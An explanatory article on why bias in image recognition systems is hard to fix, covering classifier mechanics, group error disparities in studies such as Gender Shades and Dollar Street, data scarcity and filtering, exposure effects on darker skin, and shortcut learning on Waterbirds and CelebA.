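# Why bias in image recognition systems is hard to fix

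## How an image classifier works and how it can fail one group

In 2015 Google Photos, an app that sorts a user's pictures by what they show, labelled photographs of two Black people "gorillas", according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). Image recognition software works out what a photograph contains or whose face is in it. Such software is biased when it makes more mistakes on some groups than on others. A group here is a set of images that share an attribute such as skin tone, sex or age, or a combination of an attribute and a label, such as photographs of female doctors. The cause may lie in the training images, in the way engineers trained the model, or in a rule that someone added afterwards. Different causes can produce errors that look much the same to a user, so it helps to follow one photograph through the whole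 process.

### One photograph, from pixels to screen

The software receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. The encoder, which is the largest part of the model, turns them into a much shorter list called an embedding, typically with hundreds or thousands of numbers. A single number in the embedding may not correspond to anything a person could name, but photographs with similar content tend to have similar embeddings.

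The last layer of the model, the classification head, turns the embedding into one score per label. For a label k the usual calculation is

score_k = w_k · z + b_k

where z is the embedding, w_k is a list of weights of the same length, and b_k is a constant. (The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.) A further formula brings the scores into the range from 0 to 1. The common choice when an image should get exactly one label is softmax, which divides exp(score_k) by the sum of exp(score) over all the labels. The results add up to 1, so one label can gain only at the expense of others. Where "beach" and "dog" may both be right, engineers convert each score separately. Encoder and head together make up the classifier.

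Apple has described how its iPhone Photos app used this arrangement as of iOS 16, with one encoder serving many features. Engineers trained the encoder on a few hundred million pairs of images and texts, froze it (stopped changing its numbers), and attached small heads for separate tasks. One head produces tags from a fixed list, and a user who types "beach" is searching those tags. Sharing an encoder saves space and battery, but a weakness in the embedding can affect every feature that uses it.

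An image classifier turns scores into answers using a threshold, the minimum score at which it reports a label. AWS's *DetectLabels*, the reference page for a labelling service that Amazon sells to app developers, gives the example of a seaside photograph that scores 98.5% for "lighthouse", 79.2% for "rock" and 75.1% for "sea". By default, the service returns every label that scores at least 55%, so it returns all three. If a developer sets the threshold at 80%, it returns only "lighthouse".

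After the threshold, a product layer of rules determines what a user sees. A developer can give Amazon's service a list of up to 100 labels to leave out of its results, according to AWS's *GeneralLabelsSettings*. The user won't see a label on that list even if a picture scores 99% for it.

Training changes only the numbers inside the encoder and the head, about 16 million of them in Apple's case. People choose the labels, set the threshold, and decide which labels the app suppresses. Outsiders often can't tell whether a label is missing because it scored too low or because the app suppressed it.

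### What standard training minimises

Before training, a model's scores are close to random. Engineers feed it images whose correct labels they already have, measure how wrong the scores are, and adjust the numbers slightly in the direction that makes them less wrong, many times over. Standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, aims at the lowest average over all n training images:

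average loss = (1/n) × [loss(image 1) + loss(image 2) + … + loss(image n)]

The loss is a penalty that grows as the score of the correct label falls. Training uses the loss instead of a count of mistakes because the count changes only in whole steps and so gives no direction for adjusting the model.

Nothing in this formula mentions groups, but it treats them unequally all the same. Sort the images by group and the same average becomes

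average loss = (share of group A) × (loss on A) + (share of group B) × (loss on B) + …

so each group counts in proportion to its number of images. Suppose, with invented numbers for illustration, that 95% of images come from a group on which the model errs 1% of the time, and 5% from a group on which it errs 20% of the time. The overall error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. A buyer who hears "98% accurate" has heard something true. Yet out of 10,000 images the large group has 9,500 and yields 95 mistakes, while the small group has 500 and yields 100. More than half of all mistakes fall on a twentieth of the images.

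The same arithmetic shows how weak the pressure to fix this is. Halving the large group's error, from 1% to 0.5%, lowers the average by 0.475 percentage points. To gain as much from the small group, one would have to bring its error down from 20% to 10.5%. If the two improvements compete for the same capacity in the model, standard training has no reason to prefer the one that helps the people it serves worst. (They need not compete. A large model may fit every training image almost perfectly, and the gap then opens up on new images.)

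Two measures show the problem. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, here 80%. The accuracy gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracies, here 99% minus 80%, or 19 percentage points.

Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake. A classifier makes a false positive when it gives the label "dog" to a picture without a dog, and a false negative when it fails to give that label to a picture of a dog. Raising the threshold removes some false positives but adds some false negatives. Two groups can have the same accuracy even if one gets mostly false positives and the other mostly false negatives. Definitions of fairness based on different kinds of error can also conflict.

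### Matching faces and scoring written labels

Image recognition also includes face matching, which does not use a fixed list of labels. The software computes an embedding for each of two faces and reports that they belong to the same person if the similarity between the embeddings exceeds a threshold. According to Apple, training for Photos moves embeddings of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart, and the app then groups the faces in a library by the distance between their embeddings.

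A false positive here is a match between two different people, and the false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly calls a match. The US standards institute NIST tests matching algorithms from many vendors. For *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.00003, or three in 100,000 comparisons, and then computes the rate separately by age, sex and region of birth. A threshold that meets the overall target may well miss it for older women from one region, for the reason given in the invented example above.

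Vision-language models learn from images together with text and can score an image against any written label. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce embeddings of the same length. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Within each batch, training makes each image's embedding more similar to that of its own text and less similar to those of all the other texts.

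To classify a photograph, a developer writes candidate labels, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The text encoder turns each label into an embedding. The software computes the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and each label's embedding (their dot product, once both have length 1), multiplies it by a constant, and applies softmax. *Generative Models* (2026) points out that the text embeddings serve as fixed classification weights. The developer therefore defines the classification head by writing the labels.

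Softmax compares only the labels on the list, so adding a label lowers the probabilities of the others. For example, if an image has scaled similarities of 2, 1 and 0 to three labels, softmax gives the first label 67%. Adding a fourth label with a similarity of 4 lowers the first to 11%, even though the image and the model are the same.

Radford and colleagues had CLIP classify 10,000 face photographs from FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, sex and age. CLIP chose from 14 ordinary labels for race and sex, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan") and three related to crime. It gave a non-human label to about 14% of the Black faces, compared with under 8% in every other racial category. It also gave a non-human or crime label to 35.0% of children aged three to nine. When the researchers added one more label, "child", that figure fell to 4.3%, while the figure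 for people in their twenties fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%.

These results are from 2021, and a later encoder did better on a related test. *DINOv2* (2023) trained a head with 619 labels on top of its frozen encoder and ran it on 2,955 images of people. The resulting classifier often labelled images from all groups as human, without large differences by skin tone. The paper notes that a more thorough evaluation might still reveal flaws, which seems right because the result depends on the labels as well as the encoder.

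### Gender Shades and its retests

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) did more than any other study to make testing by group normal practice. It had more than 3,400 citations according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a page by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. The study looked at a simple task that several companies sold software for at the time: labelling a photograph of a face "male" or "female".

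The usual test sets contained too few people with darker skin to reveal a problem very clearly. Buolamwini and Gebru checked two and found that 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in them had lighter skin. So they built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In April and May 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

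| Error rate | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The averages reveal little about the figures in the next column. Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone would not have been enough either, because Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men, and its errors on darker skin fell almost entirely on women. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set and at least 61% of each product's errors.

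Buolamwini and Gebru found good evidence that image quality alone does not explain this pattern. The portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, so the researchers separately analyzed the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and included people of both skin types. The pattern held, and every error Microsoft's product made on that subset was on a darker-skinned woman. This does not show that skin tone itself was the cause. The researchers suggested that facial shape, or conventions of hair and dress, might go along with skin type and be rare in the vendors' training images.

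All three companies responded quickly, releasing new versions by August 2018. On the same portraits, the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served of the four groups shrank from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate in each product. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for them, while the outside retest found 17.0%, largely because IBM had counted only answers with a confidence above 99%. Amazon's product, which the first study had left out, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

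IBM left the face recognition market in 2020. For the other vendors, the most informative retest of whether they had fixed their products, or only their results on one set of portraits, is *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*. For this 2024 paper, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues collected portraits of 6,579 professional cricketers from eight countries. On an older set of celebrity photographs, the products of Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ all had an accuracy gap between men and women of less than one percentage point. The gaps were larger on the cricketers. For women from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies, accuracy was 88.4% for Microsoft, 82.1% for Amazon and 61.3% for Face++, while for men from the same places it was at least 98.8% for all three. For women from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, accuracy was between 90% and 96%.

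Jaiswal and colleagues grouped people by country and did not measure skin type, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 2017 ones. A product can also improve at one task without improving at another. When *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) tested the same three vendors on face matching, Amazon and Face++ made too few errors to compare groups, while Microsoft's product did better on men. Still, the results for the cricketers are hard to reconcile with the view that the 2018 updates solved the problem. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), small classifiers using the embeddings of CLIP and similar models got the sex of a face right about 99.9% of the time for most models, but this does not settle the question either, because the figure is again an average over one dataset.

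An engineer who finds such a gap can intervene at five points along the photograph's path. The first is the data, where the engineer can collect more or better images of the group or correct their labels. The second is training, where the engineer can replace the plain average with a rule that gives the group more weight. Once the encoder is trained, the engineer can correct the features in its embeddings, move the threshold, or change which labels the product displays. These last three are post-hoc patches, which leave the encoder unchanged. They usually take much less computation than retraining, but they can't recover information about a group that the encoder failed to capture.

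## How scarce and poorly exposed images raise a group's error rate

Collecting more images of a badly served group often helps. After *Gender Shades*, companies gathered extra data on the groups their products had failed, which often raised average accuracy too, according to *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021). But the cost of collecting images rises quickly, and more images can't restore detail that a camera didn't record.

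### Why a small group gets a worse model

Each training step applies the average of the changes that would lower the loss on each image in a batch. If a group makes up 2% of the images, a batch of 1,000 contains about 20 images of that group. The changes that help with the other 980 often help with those 20 too, because they share features such as eyes and edges.

Scarce images raise a group's error rate when classifying them requires features that are of little use for other groups. For example, a feature that distinguishes closely braided hairstyles lowers the loss on only a handful of images, so training only weakly favors it, and an encoder of limited size may never learn it. If it doesn't, photographs that differ mainly in braiding get almost the same embedding, and a classification head can hardly separate them.

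The push gets stronger as training goes on, because the loss on common images shrinks and the rare ones account for more of the remaining loss. A large model may eventually fit all 20, but with so few examples it can fit them in many ways, some of which depend on accidents such as the wall behind one person. Having few images also leaves the decision boundary, the surface in the space of embeddings where the highest-scoring label changes, only loosely constrained.

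When a training set has few images of a group, some variations within the group never appear. Suppose one in 200 photographs of a group shows a particular head covering. A set of 10,000 photographs of the group will contain about 50 examples, but a set of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none (0.995 to the power of 100). If it contains none, the model will treat the head covering like whatever it most resembles in the other images.

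Rolf and colleagues work through a simple case in which one can see exactly which images help whom. Two groups share the d weights of a linear model, but each group has a constant of its own. With m training images from a group and n images in total, the expected squared error on that group is

σ² × (1 + 1/m + a term of order d/n)

where σ² is random noise that no model can predict. Everybody's images help to estimate the shared weights. Only the group's own m images help with its constant, and for a small group 1/m is large.

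### How error falls as a group grows

No such exact formula exists for a deep network, so Rolf and colleagues assumed a similar shape and fitted it to experiments:

error on the group ≈ a × m^(−p) + b × n^(−q) + c

The first part of a group's error rate shrinks only with more images of that group, the second shrinks with more images of any kind, and c is the error that remains however many images one collects.

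In an invented example that ignores the second part, a group with m images has an error rate of 0.02 + 0.5 × m^(−0.25). The rate is 12% with 625 images, 7% with 10,000, and 4.5% with 160,000. More images can't bring the error below 2%, and halving the part above that floor, from 10 points to 5 and then to 2.5, takes sixteen times as many images each time.

The exponent p, which sets how quickly a group's error falls as images of that group are added, varies a lot in practice. Rolf and colleagues trained models on many subsets of five datasets, two of them image datasets. In one, models classified the thing in a picture as moving by air or by land, with animals and vehicles as the groups. The exponent was near 0.5 for both groups, so about four times as many images would halve the part of the error that depends on the group's own image count. Vehicle pictures did almost nothing for accuracy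 on animals. In the other, models classified skin lesions as malignant or benign in patients above and below the age of 55. There p was 0.20 for the older patients and 0.13 for the younger ones. Taken literally, these values mean that halving the same part of the error would require 32 times as many images for the older group and about 200 times as many for the younger.

The fitted curve shouldn't be taken literally, because quite different parameters can fit the same results, as the paper warns. In a trial with book reviews, the researchers drew ten small pilot samples and used each to calculate how best to split a collection of 40,000 new reviews between two genres. The recommended share for one genre ranged from practically nothing to 82%. The curve's general shape, with large early gains and small later ones, is much better supported than any particular number.

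The shape has a consequence that I would not expect most buyers of data to guess, so it is worth working out.

Even a company that wants only the best average accuracy should collect more images of small groups than their share of the population, because an extra image lowers the error rate more for a group with few images. If the groups are equally hard, the formula implies that a group's best share of the training set is proportional to (population share)^(1/(1+p)). With p = 0.25, a group that makes up 5% of the population should make up about 8.7% of the images. This reasoning applies while someone is still choosing which images to collect. Once the images are fixed, standard training gives little weight to a small group's errors.

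The formula is less useful when a model's accuracy on a group hardly depends on how many of that group's images it was trained on. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained pretrained models further on datasets of constant size, varying a group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether the further training included only older patients or none. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not been trained on any from that source.

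Three common explanations failed to predict which groups would benefit: how rare the group had been in the earlier training, how poorly the model had performed on it at the start, and how unevenly the labels were spread within it. The distance between the groups' embeddings was a better predictor. If two groups' embeddings overlap, a classification head can't distinguish the groups, so images from either are about equally useful for training it. Alloula and colleagues proved a version of this for when engineers retrain only the head. This helps groups that the encoder already handles like everyone else, but the encoder itself still needs training data.

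### Rare things in web data

Training images usually come from the web, where nobody decides how many pictures of each thing there should be. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) looked for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, animals and activities, in datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. They counted a pair only if the caption mentioned the concept and an image tagger also found it in the picture. More than two thirds of the concepts they charted were close to absent. The datasets were surprisingly similar in which concepts were rare, even though different teams had collected and cleaned them in different ways.

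The researchers then compared these counts with the accuracy of CLIP models trained on the same data. Each tenfold increase in a concept's count came with roughly the same gain in accuracy. As a hypothetical example, if going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures adds 8 percentage points, gaining another 8 takes a total of about 100,000 pictures.

Part of the link between rarity and error may arise because rare things are also harder to recognize. A wormsnake, one of the rarest concepts in the study, is easier to confuse with its relatives than a dog is. Two checks suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The link remained when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and it also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial image-text pairs with a different mix of concepts. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware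 Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it deliberately changed how often concepts appeared. A model that saw rare concepts more often during training did better on them than a comparison model that had seen twice as many samples overall, and did only slightly worse on common concepts.

Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 test images of 290 of the rarest concepts and ran 40 CLIP models on them. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. The gap was smaller for larger models, so the method alone does not determine its size.

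Groups are often combinations of concepts, and a combination can be scarce even when each concept is common. A dataset may contain many pictures of women and many of firefighters but few of female firefighters. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that CLIP's accuracy closely followed how much more often two concepts appear together in captions than their separate frequencies would predict.

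The training data of commercial models are mostly secret, so the same test is hard to run on them. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) used the frequency of emotion words in books as a stand-in for their frequency in training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL recognised emotions with common names better than those with rare names, using either English or Chinese word counts. Books differ greatly from image captions, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

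### Countries and household incomes

Items in poor households are often rare in web data, or look different from other items with the same name. The usual test for this is Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday items in homes around the world, with each household's income. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six systems, including five commercial services as they were in February 2019, on a version covering 264 homes in 54 countries. People checked whether any of a system's top five labels for each photograph was right.

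Image recognition systems were about 10% less accurate for households living on less than $50 a month than for those living on more than $3,500, and about 15 percentage points less accurate for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. Microsoft's service labelled a photograph of soap in a Nepalese home as food, cheese and bread, and the other systems also labelled it as food. Soap in a British home was in a dispenser next to a sink, and several systems at least recognised the bathroom. A toothbrush in a home without a bathroom similarly lacks the surroundings that could help a system identify it.

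DeVries and colleagues point to two causes in the data. Well-known image datasets contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, where a large share of the world's people live. The datasets' makers also tended to search the web in English, and a search for "wedding" in English brings up different pictures from the same search in Hindi.

Much larger datasets have not removed the income gap. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models of three sizes on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, using the same amount of computation each time. The table shows the difference in accuracy between income levels on Dollar Street, in percentage points.

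| Model size | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

The paper's conclusion that scaling to 100 billion pairs reduces disparities holds for a second test, GeoDE, where world regions differed by only a few points to begin with. On Dollar Street, only the small model's gap shrank with both increases in data. The large model's gap ended almost exactly where it had started, and the medium model's grew slightly. The extra data did help the medium model recognize places. Given a few examples per place, it correctly located 41.7% of Dollar Street photographs with 100 billion pairs, up from 35.9% with 10 billion.

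Newer encoders show much the same pattern. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports a slightly smaller income gap than its predecessor's. *STAMP* (2026), which compared many models on 1,600 Dollar Street images, found that stronger models do better at all income levels but gain more on images from richer households.

If scarcity were the only cause, a hundred times more images should shrink the gap considerably. The test itself may account for part of the gap. Dollar Street files a clay pot for keeping food cool under "refrigerator", and a model that doesn't call it one scores lower. Using a language model to compare category names with images, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Culture Affordance Atlas* that on average 38% of the images in a Dollar Street category show something other than what its name suggests. When they replaced the names with functions, so that a straw mat counted as an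 "object that provides a place to sleep" instead of a "bed", the gap between rich and poor households in CLIP's results shrank by a median of 6 percentage points.

Scarcity could still play a large part. Nwatu and colleagues checked the label lists of well-known datasets for the 100 least frequent objects in their relabelled collection, such as the calabash and the earthen pot. ImageNet's list included eight of them, and COCO's included two.

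### How filters thin out groups further

Developers usually filter the image-text pairs they download, often with CLIP, because much of the text next to web images is useless as a description. They discard a pair if the cosine similarity between its image and text embeddings is below a threshold. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a public collection, with the threshold set to keep the top 30%.

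Image-text pairs with English text passed the filter 48% of the time, far above the average. Pairs from the web domains of non-Western countries passed less often than those from Western ones. Pairs whose text contained words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than those with other words for identities. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, there were 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where a group that is already scarce loses a larger share of its images.

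Race did not follow that pattern. Images that CLIP placed closest to Black faces passed most often, and those closest to Asian faces least often, with White faces second from the bottom. Software assigned all these group labels and makes some mistakes, and some groups may appear more on websites with careful captions. The filter can have these effects without any prejudice against a group, because CLIP gives low similarity to pairs it matches poorly after seeing few like them in training. The filter then keeps those pairs out of the next model's training data as well.

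Filtering training data by language can widen the accuracy gap between rich and poor households. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained only on image-text pairs with English text against models trained on pairs from the whole web, with the text translated into English. The English-only models recognised 29.9% of items from the poorest Dollar Street households and 62.4% from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With worldwide data the gap was 27.4 points. The worldwide models scored about 2 points lower on ImageNet, though, so a developer who looks only at that benchmark will choose the English-only data.

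Wang and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they used CLIP to select 5 billion pairs from their collection. The model trained on those pairs did better on the standard Western tests, but worse on tests of cultural diversity, than one trained on an unfiltered English sample of the same size.

### Exposure and skin tone

An image can be in the dataset and still contain little information about the person in it. A camera measures how much light reaches each point of its sensor, and usually stores the result as a whole number from 0 to 255. Darker skin reflects less light, so if the exposure is set for a bright background or a paler person, a dark-skinned face is stored using only the lowest few numbers.

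A simplified example shows how underexposure loses detail. Suppose two neighbouring patches of skin differ in brightness by 4%. They differ by six steps on a face recorded at around 150 out of 255, but by only about half a step on a face recorded at around 12. Rounding may well give both darker patches the same number, and random sensor noise can hide any difference that remains. Brightening the picture afterwards multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so it can't restore the difference. Software can add plausible skin texture, but it gets that texture from other people's faces. Over-exposure also loses detail, because everything above 255 is recorded as 255.

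In face matching, poorly exposed images typically cause false negatives, which are failures to match two photographs of the same person. NIST attributes differences in false negatives largely to photography, such as under-exposure of dark-skinned people, over-exposure of fair-skinned people, and cameras not adjusted for very tall or very short people, which capture the face at an angle. It measures these errors by comparing medium-quality airport immigration photographs with good portraits. False positives differ between groups even when both pictures are excellent. NIST attributes this mainly to similar anatomy, and adds that scarce training images can shift one group's scores.

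Lighting also affects false positives. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) measured the brightness of facial skin in 127,319 police photographs with controlled lighting and plain grey backgrounds. On a scale from 0 to 255, the average was 139 for African-American men and 144 for African-American women, compared with 188 for white men and 191 for white women. They then compared pairs of different people, using an openly available matcher called ArcFace and a commercial one. For each matcher, they chose the threshold that gave white men one false match in 10,000 comparisons.

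Both matchers gave two under-exposed faces higher similarity scores than two well-exposed ones. For African-American women, ArcFace's false match rate rose from 33 to 49 in 10,000 when both faces were under-exposed. Over-exposure had the same effect on white people, with the rate for white men rising from 1.0 to 2.6 in 10,000 when both faces were strongly over-exposed. Poorly exposed pictures contain less of the detail needed to tell two people apart.

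But large differences remained among faces with medium exposure. The table gives false matches per 10,000 comparisons between two such faces.

| Matcher | White men | White women | African-American men | African-American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 32.7 |
| Commercial | 1.0 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

Poor exposure raised ArcFace's false match rate for African-American women by half, but even at medium exposure their rate was nine times that of white women. On the same photographs, the commercial matcher made the most false matches on white women. So exposure explains part of the problem, and something about how each company or research team built its matcher explains much of the rest.

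A later study, *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025), used the same collection of police photographs to examine pairs in which both photographs showed the same woman. White women's pairs got lower similarity scores than African-American women's, and many of the white women's faces were partly washed out. When the researchers selected 1,000 pairs per group whose two photographs had almost the same brightness, the distance between the groups' scores fell by 47%. Selecting pairs by how brightness was spread across the face reduced it by up to 58%. Scores improved for both groups. Because the researchers selected existing photographs instead of taking new ones, other things may have differed as well, such as the time between the two pictures. Still, adjusting the light for each person, as Wu and colleagues recommend, is cheap in a passport office, though it can't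 improve the billions of photographs that already exist.

### Balanced datasets without balanced accuracy

Equal numbers of training images don't guarantee equal accuracy across groups. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) trained a face matcher from scratch on equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of images of each sex. The matcher was still less accurate on women.

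*How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020) went further by testing seven mixes. A review, *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), reproduces the results for five mixes of equal size. The table gives the percentage of same-person pairs that the matcher accepted when its threshold allowed one false match in 100,000.

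| Share of women in training data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 99.50 | 99.21 | 99.24 | 98.59 | 90.91 |
| White women | 94.94 | 96.51 | 97.45 | 97.57 | 97.71 |
| African-American men | 99.81 | 99.78 | 99.72 | 99.43 | 94.79 |
| African-American women | 97.88 | 98.58 | 98.44 | 98.85 | 98.35 |

Representation matters at the extremes. Accuracy on men was much lower when the training data contained no men, and accuracy on white women was lowest when it contained no women. Between those extremes, representation made surprisingly little difference. Accuracy on white women was 97.45% with the balanced set and only 97.71% with an all-female set, still well below the 99.24% for white men with the balanced set. The gap between men and women was smallest when 75% of the data showed women, but for white people this was mostly because accuracy on men fell.

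Results for race also count against the assumption that balanced training data minimizes bias. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, found less bias after training on African faces alone than after training on a balanced set. Mixes with extra African faces also gave more equitable results than the balanced set.

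Defenders of better data can reasonably reply that these studies balanced only the number of images per group, not the variation within each group. Ten thousand photographs of 200 actresses at film premieres count the same as ten thousand photographs of 5,000 women at work, at home and on the bus. If women's hairstyles and make-up vary more than men's, an equal number of images will cover less of that variation. Rolf and colleagues similarly concede that the number of images, which their own formula uses, is an imperfect proxy for representation. They also give an example in which more data did harm, where leaving one large study of benign skin lesions out of the training set (7,401 of 16,965 images) improved the model's results on patients from the other studies.

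The explanation that some variation is missing is probably right, but it is hard to test until someone specifies which variation. Albiero and colleagues checked a few candidates by restricting their test images to neutral expressions, then to faces looking straight ahead, and then to foreheads free of hair and hats. The gap between men and women persisted each time. Counting people instead of pictures is not enough either, because Gwilliam and colleagues sometimes raised accuracy for all racial groups by adding photographs of the same people rather than new people. A vendor who advertises a "balanced" training set therefore tells buyers very little about how well the product will work on their own photographs.

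## How classifiers learn shortcuts and amplify stereotypes

When a combination such as female firefighters is rare in the training images, a classifier can also learn to treat one trait as evidence against the other. Celebrity photographs, for example, show many men but few blond men, so a classifier learning to recognise blond hair can lower its average error by treating a person's sex as evidence about their hair. Adding more pictures of men won't help if nearly all the new ones show dark hair.

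Used this way, a person's sex is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training images but is not what the label means. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that learning shortcuts is the common cause of many failures of deep learning.

### Why lower average error rewards shortcuts

Standard training rewards the use of any feature that correlates with a label, because the loss doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its scores. Communications of the ACM reports two examples from Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT. Crabs in ImageNet often lie on dinner plates, so a plate becomes evidence for "crab". Medical images showing tuberculosis often come from poorer countries with older scanners, so models learn to associate the scanners' digital traces with the disease.

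A classifier can score well by relying on a shortcut. Suppose that 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A rule based only on the background would be 95% accurate without using any feature of the bird, but it would misclassify every waterbird over land and every landbird over water. On a test set that shows each kind of bird equally often over both backgrounds, its accuracy would be 50%.

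A classifier that uses the bird itself still benefits from also using the background. Suppose a waterbird's shape favours "waterbird" by 9 to 1, while the forest behind it favours "landbird" by 19 to 1 (95% against 5%). If the two clues are independent and both kinds of bird are equally common, the combined odds are 19 to 9 for "landbird". The classifier gets this bird wrong, but weighing the clues this way produces the fewest mistakes on average. Minimising average error therefore requires some reliance on shortcuts, even if the training works perfectly.

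### Waterbirds and CelebA

Researchers mostly study shortcuts on two datasets that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues set up in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). For one of them, Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests.

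Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. In the training set, 95% of the images of each kind of bird have the matching background, and the smallest group, waterbirds over land, has only 56 of the 4,795 images. In the test set, each kind appears equally often over both backgrounds, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

CelebA is an existing collection of celebrity faces. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the shortcut is sex, which again gives four groups. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.9%. Unlike Waterbirds, CelebA consists of real photographs, and nobody arranged the correlation between hair colour and sex.

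The table shows the results of standard training in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments and in a later paper, *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023).

| Dataset | Source | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds | *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* | 98.1% | 70.7% |
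| CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* | 95.3% | 44.9% |

With two labels, 41% accuracy is worse than guessing. Both averages weight each group by its share of the training images, so the rare groups hardly affect them.

Sagawa and colleagues' models labelled at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, including the rare ones. But when the researchers stopped standard training early, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was only 7.1% on training images and 6.7% on test images, close to the 0% that a rule using only the background would score. So the model learned the background first. Further training raised accuracy on this group to 60% on new images and 100% on training images, which shows that the model learned a good deal about birds but also memorised exceptions. Other training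 methods, such as giving the worst group more weight, can raise worst-group accuracy considerably.

The CelebA figures are less precise than they look. According to *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026), the test set contains only 180 blond men, so one more error lowers accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point.

### Why easy features win

Models give features that are easy to extract more weight than their ability to predict the label justifies. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 always came with a truck, so either half was enough to get every label right. All the networks the researchers trained relied entirely on the digit, and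 replacing the vehicle made no difference to their answers.

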